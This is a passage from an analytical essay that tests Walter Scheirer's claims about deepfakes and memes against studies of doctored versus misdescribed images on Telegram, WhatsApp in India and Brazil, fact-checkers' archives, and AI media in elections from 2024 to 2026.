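The choice of accounts could also explain some of the jump in 2022. Helin writes that the milblogger scene became widely known that year, and *Another battlefield*, from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), describes how much Telegram's role expanded after the invasion. If the experts chose bloggers who were prominent by then, they will have favoured accounts that grew because of the war, and such a list would almost inevitably show a jump in 2022. To avoid this, the team could fix a list of accounts in advance, follow it through several crises, and publish its warnings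 before anyone knows how each crisis ends. Verdeja told Sieff that the team had traced the rise "in near-real time", but the published analysis is retrospective and uses posts collected up to May 2023.

### Posting more is not the same as spreading further

Even a reliable count of posts would be little help in tracing how an image spreads. If a picture appears in 200 channels, one blogger may have posted it first and the others copied him, or all 200 may have taken it from the same television broadcast. The count is the same either way, but knowing who posted it first would help only in the first case. The count also doesn't measure how many people saw the picture, since one channel may have a hundred subscribers and another a million.

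To trace an image's path, researchers need to know who posted each copy, when, and preferably from whom they got it. A report from the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET, 2023) takes a step in this direction. Its researchers grouped memes from a fringe platform by theme, such as race or violence, and analyzed the network of users to compare how fast memes on different themes spread through it at different times. Theisen and colleagues had the accounts and dates to do something similar on Telegram, but their published analysis covers only how much the bloggers posted and what the pictures looked like.

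## How much is doctored, and how much is real but misdescribed

Scheirer used to sound more worried about deepfakes. In the University of Notre Dame's 2020 announcement of the early warning system, he said that "the disinformation age is here" and asked readers to imagine a video that set one world leader against another with words neither had said, but he gave no real example of one. The Indonesian examples in the same announcement were much cruder, such as invented stories carrying the logos of real news outlets.

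By May 2021 Scheirer had changed his emphasis. He, Yankoski and Weninger argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that AI countermeasures should focus on "popular, not perfect, fakes". In the passage the Social Science Research Council reprints, they write that deepfakes had not influenced the 2020 US presidential election or shaped any major world event, and that cruder manipulations and "simple misrepresentations" can be far more effective. Their example, the crease in Joe Biden's shirt, shows that a simple misrepresentation can spread widely, but not that it changed any votes, and they had no successful political deepfake to compare it with.

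The third version of the view, the one in Beasley's profile, came with Scheirer's 2023 book, *A History of Fake Things on the Internet*. In this version, most manipulated images are parody or satire and do harm mainly when outsiders misread them. "The out-group just hasn't figured it out," he told IEEE Spectrum. The book supports this with a history of playful fakes from Greek pottery onwards, and with the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between a lie, which is an attempt to deceive somebody for a specific, limited purpose, and bullshit, which is empty talk by a person who doesn't care what is true. Scheirer thinks memes are too creative and too rich in information to be either, and that they typically have no immediate, limited objective. That may be right for most memes, but it poorly describes a false quotation that a campaign puts next to an opponent's face the week before a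 vote.

Scheirer's evidence about how common harmless fakes are is weaker than his historical evidence. It comes from what his laboratory noticed while working on detection, and from an exercise described in the Nautilus interview *Stop Worrying About Deepfakes* (2023). Scheirer sent his students to search the internet for AI-doctored videos, and they found "memes all the way down". The interview gives neither the number of videos nor the search method. The exercise is also biased, because the students would have missed any deepfake good enough to fool them.

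Neither Scheirer's Indonesian study nor his Telegram study separates misleading pictures that were doctored from those that are real but misdescribed. The best evidence on that split comes from teams who asked people to check images one at a time.

### The Indian WhatsApp images

For *Images and Misinformation in Political Groups*, Kiran Garimella and Dean Eckles joined more than 5,000 public WhatsApp groups about politics and collected 1.6 million images between October 2018 and June 2019, a period that included India's general election. Three journalists with fact-checking experience labelled 2,500 of the images, made up of a random sample of 500 and the 2,000 most shared. The journalists could see the chat around each image and run a reverse image search, which looks for other copies online.

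About 10 percent of the images that people shared were known misinformation, according to the abstract of the published version. The figure in the preprint is 13 percent, made up of 10 percent that was obviously false to the journalists and 3 percent that fact-checkers had already debunked. The true figure could be higher than either, because the journalists could not decide on about 42 percent of shares, and some of those images were presumably false too.

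Garimella and Eckles then sorted the false images by type:

| Type of false image | Share |
|---|---|
| Old image with a false context | about 34% |
| Meme with a false quotation or statistic | about 30% |
| Doctored image | about 10% |
| Other, such as health scares and fake alerts | the remainder, about 26% |

Recontextualized old images outnumbered doctored ones by more than three to one. The old images included pictures that supposedly showed India's attack on Pakistan in early 2019. The doctored images, which Garimella and Eckles describe as simple, included a picture of a politician looking at pornography. One meme had an invented quotation from Bill Gates.

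These numbers support the 2021 version of Scheirer's view better than the 2023 version. Perfect forgeries hardly mattered in this collection, and "simple misrepresentations" were the largest group. But an old photograph of an explosion isn't openly fake, because viewers can't tell from the image that the explosion happened in another year or country. The memes don't fit the 2023 version very well either. Anyone can see that somebody added text to a picture of Bill Gates, but they can't see from the meme that he never said the words.

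The percentages probably describe widely shared false images better than ordinary ones, because most of the false images the team sorted must have come from the sample of most shared images. That sample was four times as large as the random sample, and journalists marked about 26 percent of it as misinformation, compared with 13 percent of the random sample.

Public groups are also only one part of WhatsApp. *What Circulates on Partisan WhatsApp in India?* (Chauchard and Garimella, 2022) covers 533 closed groups that local party workers ran in the state of Uttar Pradesh. Coders reviewed around 40,000 images and found that misinformation and hateful content together made up only a few percent. Much of the rest was greetings, religious pictures and entertainment. The researchers needed the party workers' permission and got usable data from about a third of those they asked, so the more careful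 groups may be over-represented. The ordinary members, who posted most of the content, did not know researchers were there.

### Debunked images that kept circulating

A collection of false images from Brazil's 2018 election has no comparable breakdown by type. In *A Dataset of Fact-Checked Images Shared on WhatsApp* (2020), Reis, Melo and colleagues matched pictures from public political groups in Brazil and India against fact-checking organizations' archives. They found 135 false images in the Brazilian groups, where people had shared them 2,209 times. The Indian set has 897 images and 57,766 shares. It is larger partly because the team monitored over 5,000 Indian groups and only about 400 Brazilian ones, and partly because it includes the images the three Indian journalists had labelled.

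The difference between 135 and 897 therefore doesn't show that India had more misinformation. Reis and colleagues also cite an earlier Brazilian study in which 88 percent of the most popular images from the month before the election were false or misleading. That figure covers only the images at the very top of the popularity ranking, where the Indian samples show that the share of falsehoods can be much higher than in a random selection.

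A related paper, *Can WhatsApp benefit from debunked fact-checked stories to reduce misinformation?* (2020), uses the 135 Brazilian and 205 Indian images to measure how much sharing took place after a fact-checker had published a correction. These later shares made up 40.7 percent of the total in Brazil and 82.2 percent in India. One Indian image was shared more than 1,000 times, and without it the Indian figure falls to 71.7 percent.

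Fact-checking may be more effective in India than these figures suggest, since nobody knows how often people would have shared the images without the corrections. Also, if fact-checkers had debunked an old photograph before the researchers began collecting, every share of it they recorded would count as coming after the correction. Recycled photographs are common in India, so this could explain some of the gap between the two countries.

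The late shares do point to a fairly simple defence. WhatsApp can't read encrypted messages on its servers, but the paper proposes that each phone could hold a list of short numerical fingerprints of debunked images and check a picture against it before sending. The phone wouldn't need to judge whether anyone had edited the image, so the method would work as well for a recontextualized photograph as for a doctored one. It would also flag a genuine photograph shared with a correct description, so the warning would need to identify the false story.

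### Why fact-checkers' archives look different from a feed

The largest count covers many countries and years. Dufour, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *AMMEBA*, a study led by Google researchers, had 83 trained people classify the false claims in 135,838 English-language fact checks. About 80 percent of recent claims relied on an image, video or audio recording. For images, the team distinguished three main kinds of manipulation, which can overlap:

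- A *context manipulation* is a recontextualized image, except that somebody may also have edited the picture.
- A *content manipulation* is a doctored image, whether somebody made it with traditional editing or with AI.
- A *text-based image* is a written claim in the form of a picture, and any photograph beside the text is irrelevant to it.

Context manipulations were the most common kind throughout the period and still made up a majority when the collection ended in November 2023. Text-based images came second and content manipulations last. This order matches the Indian count, although the categories differ somewhat and most of the fact checks did not concern India.

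Memes and misdescribed photographs overlap, because in most of the context manipulations the false description was written on the image itself. Such a picture looks like a meme and spreads like one, since people can share it without retyping the claim. Scheirer's software might well group it with memes, even though a fact-checker would record it as a real photograph with a false description.

If one person makes an edited picture as a joke and another reposts it without the signs that it was a joke, the Google team classifies the main manipulation as one of context. Scheirer describes the same misreading by outsiders. The typology has no separate category for such cases, so the majority for context manipulation doesn't show how often jokes are misread.

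AI images were rare in the archive until the spring of 2023, then rose quickly. By the end of the collection they were nearly as common as traditional photo edits, though misdescribed images were still more common than content manipulations as a whole. Some of the rise reflects what fact-checkers chose to write about. When an AI picture of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket went viral, the average number of fact checks per AI image jumped, then soon fell back to about the level for other edited images. Dufour and colleagues counted each image only once in their percentages, but fact-checkers who look for AI images will still find more of them.

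This selection affects every sample that starts from fact checks. Fact-checkers pick claims that are popular, potentially harmful and possible to check. They have no reason to investigate a birthday greeting, or a politician's head on a cartoon body that nobody takes seriously. Platforms also delete some of the worst material before researchers can see it. If a fact-checker failed to notice that an image was AI-generated, the Google team's classification missed it too.

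The archives can't refute Scheirer's claim that most manipulated images are harmless, because they leave out the harmless ones. If a feed contained 950 edited pictures that everyone recognized as jokes, 50 doctored pictures that deceived people, and 150 real photographs with false captions, Scheirer would be right that 95 percent of the edited images were harmless. A fact-checker's archive of the same feed would omit the jokes and accurately show that, among the images that mislead people, real photographs with false captions outnumber doctored ones three to one.

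### AI images in elections since 2024

The 2024 elections were the first big test of Scheirer's view after convincing AI tools became easy to use, and it mostly held up. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed cases for *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* and concluded that political misinformation "is not an AI problem". They had predicted that AI would not cause a misinformation apocalypse, so they were partly checking their own forecast. A news summary, *AI disinformation had no impact on 2024 European elections report finds*, lists 16 viral cases for the British election and 11 for the European Parliament and French elections combined. The study it summarizes found that most of these cases reinforced what people already believed.

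Those numbers are small, but "no impact" is too strong. A list of viral cases contains only the fakes somebody noticed, and a fake that reinforces existing beliefs might persuade supporters to vote. Election Analysis' *The threat to democracy that wasn't?* agrees that Britain's vote was not "the AI election", but describes convincing fake audio of two Labour candidates. One of them, Wes Streeting, kept his seat by 528 votes. No one has shown that the recording lost him any votes, but a small effect could have mattered in a contest that close.

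In *Seeing is believing?* (2025), Anstead and Cammaerts compared AI content with other visual misinformation. They set up dummy accounts that followed prominent left-wing or right-wing users and collected 402 misleading items during the 2024 elections in Belgium, France, Britain and the United States. AI-generated content was a majority only in the United States. Elsewhere, cropped, edited or mislabelled pictures and videos were more common. The country comparison is rough because the Belgian sample had only 24 items and the accounts were shown what committed partisans see.

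Satire made up 52.2 percent of the British items, which is close to what Scheirer would expect, but Anstead and Cammaerts draw a more worrying lesson from the material. One AI image showed Keir Starmer, the Labour leader, in a rainbow hijab. It's unlikely that anyone thought the picture was real, but its political message about race and sexuality was plain. An image like this can bring supporters of an extreme idea together because they understand it, even if it misleads no one.

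### Cheap realism, and jokes that are meant seriously

Realistic fakes have since become much easier to make. Utah Valley University's *Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security Phase II* (2026) found that only 16.4 percent of participants in an experiment correctly identified a deepfake after watching it, and 58.7 percent were convinced that synthetic videos were real. Rikard-Bell's *Think you can spot a deepfake?* (2026) reports that the researchers made the fakes with public tools and an old student laptop. People fooled by a video won't necessarily change their vote, but the result removes one reason to expect realistic fakes to stay rare.

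This is a serious problem for Scheirer because the best evidence for his view also gives a reason to doubt it. Dufour and colleagues suggest that misdescribed photographs were common because they were the easiest to produce. A person needed only a picture and a false sentence, while a convincing edit took skill. If ease explains why misdescribed photographs were more common than doctored ones, that could change once a person can make a realistic video from a single sentence. Reverse image search, the usual defence against recycled photographs, is also less useful against AI images, because a newly generated image has no earlier copy to find.

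Recontextualized photographs won't disappear, since they are still free and contain real detail that no one has to invent. The change in the mix of doctored and misdescribed images is hard to measure, and the most dramatic numbers don't help much. A deepfake researcher writing in Fortune (2025) cites an estimate by the security firm DeepStrike that the number of deepfakes online rose from about 500,000 in 2023 to 8 million in 2025, with annual growth "nearing 900%". But those counts imply a fourfold rise each year, or 300 percent growth, and they aren't limited to politics. Asking people what they have seen doesn't work either. In a poll by the British think tank Demos, reported by Cooke (2026), 39 percent were unsure whether they had ever seen a deepfake.

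Individual cases at least show that realistic fakes have entered ordinary campaigning. Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) describes an AI-generated advertisement from the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the party's campaign arm for the US Senate, in which the Texas Democrat James Talarico seems to speak to the camera, though he never filmed it. The American Prospect's *American politics inundated with AI deepfakes* (2026) reports that the fake Talarico reads out the real Talarico's years-old social media posts, with "AI Generated" in tiny letters. The advertisement combines a fabricated performance with genuine source material and a disclosure that many viewers would miss, so it is neither a perfect forgery nor an obvious fake. Professional editors can make mistakes too. According to WBUR (2025), Fox News at first covered AI-generated videos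 about food stamps as if they were real.

The American government has made the word "meme" a less reliable sign that an image is harmless. Some of its AI posts are as openly fake as Scheirer would want. A reporter on South Carolina Public Radio (2025) doubted that anyone watching a video of Donald Trump in a fighter jet thought he was really flying it. But in January 2026 a White House account posted a photograph of a Black protester in Minnesota that somebody had altered to darken her skin and show her in tears. The White House responded to criticism by saying that "the memes will continue". David Rand, a misinformation researcher at Cornell University, says in Fortune's *The White House vows 'the memes will continue'* (2026) that calling the image a meme looks like an attempt to pass it off as a joke. By this field's definitions it was a doctored image, because it gave viewers no visible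 sign that her tears were fake.

Scheirer answered some of this in 2023, before most of these cases, when he told *Nautilus* that people had feared since 2017 that a deepfake would change an election or set off political violence, and that "none of that has transpired". He sees the fear as part of a cycle that recurs with each new technology, and in Beasley's profile he compares it to the alarm over Photoshop in the 1990s. The comparison is a fair warning against panic but a weaker forecast, because Photoshop still required time and some skill, and AI has largely removed the need for both. The *Nautilus* article opens with a small counterexample, a fake photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon that briefly moved the stock market in spring 2023.

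His position on jokes is better than the slogan about outsiders suggests. He told the University of Notre Dame that obviously fake content worried him more than the perfect fake, since a funny message "can still be dangerous". He told IEEE Spectrum that Trump's 2016 campaign succeeded with outrageous images that looked like parody but carried a serious political message. That account fits the Starmer picture well, but it conflicts with the idea that harm comes mainly from misunderstanding, because a campaign that uses a joke this way wants its audience to understand the message.

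His answer on realistic fakes has held up less well. In April 2024, he told *USA Today* that a picture was most likely AI-generated, citing its hands and badly drawn fingers, according to the university's *Walter Scheirer* page. By the end of 2025, the deepfake researcher in *Fortune* judged that fakes on social media were realistic enough to reliably fool non-experts.
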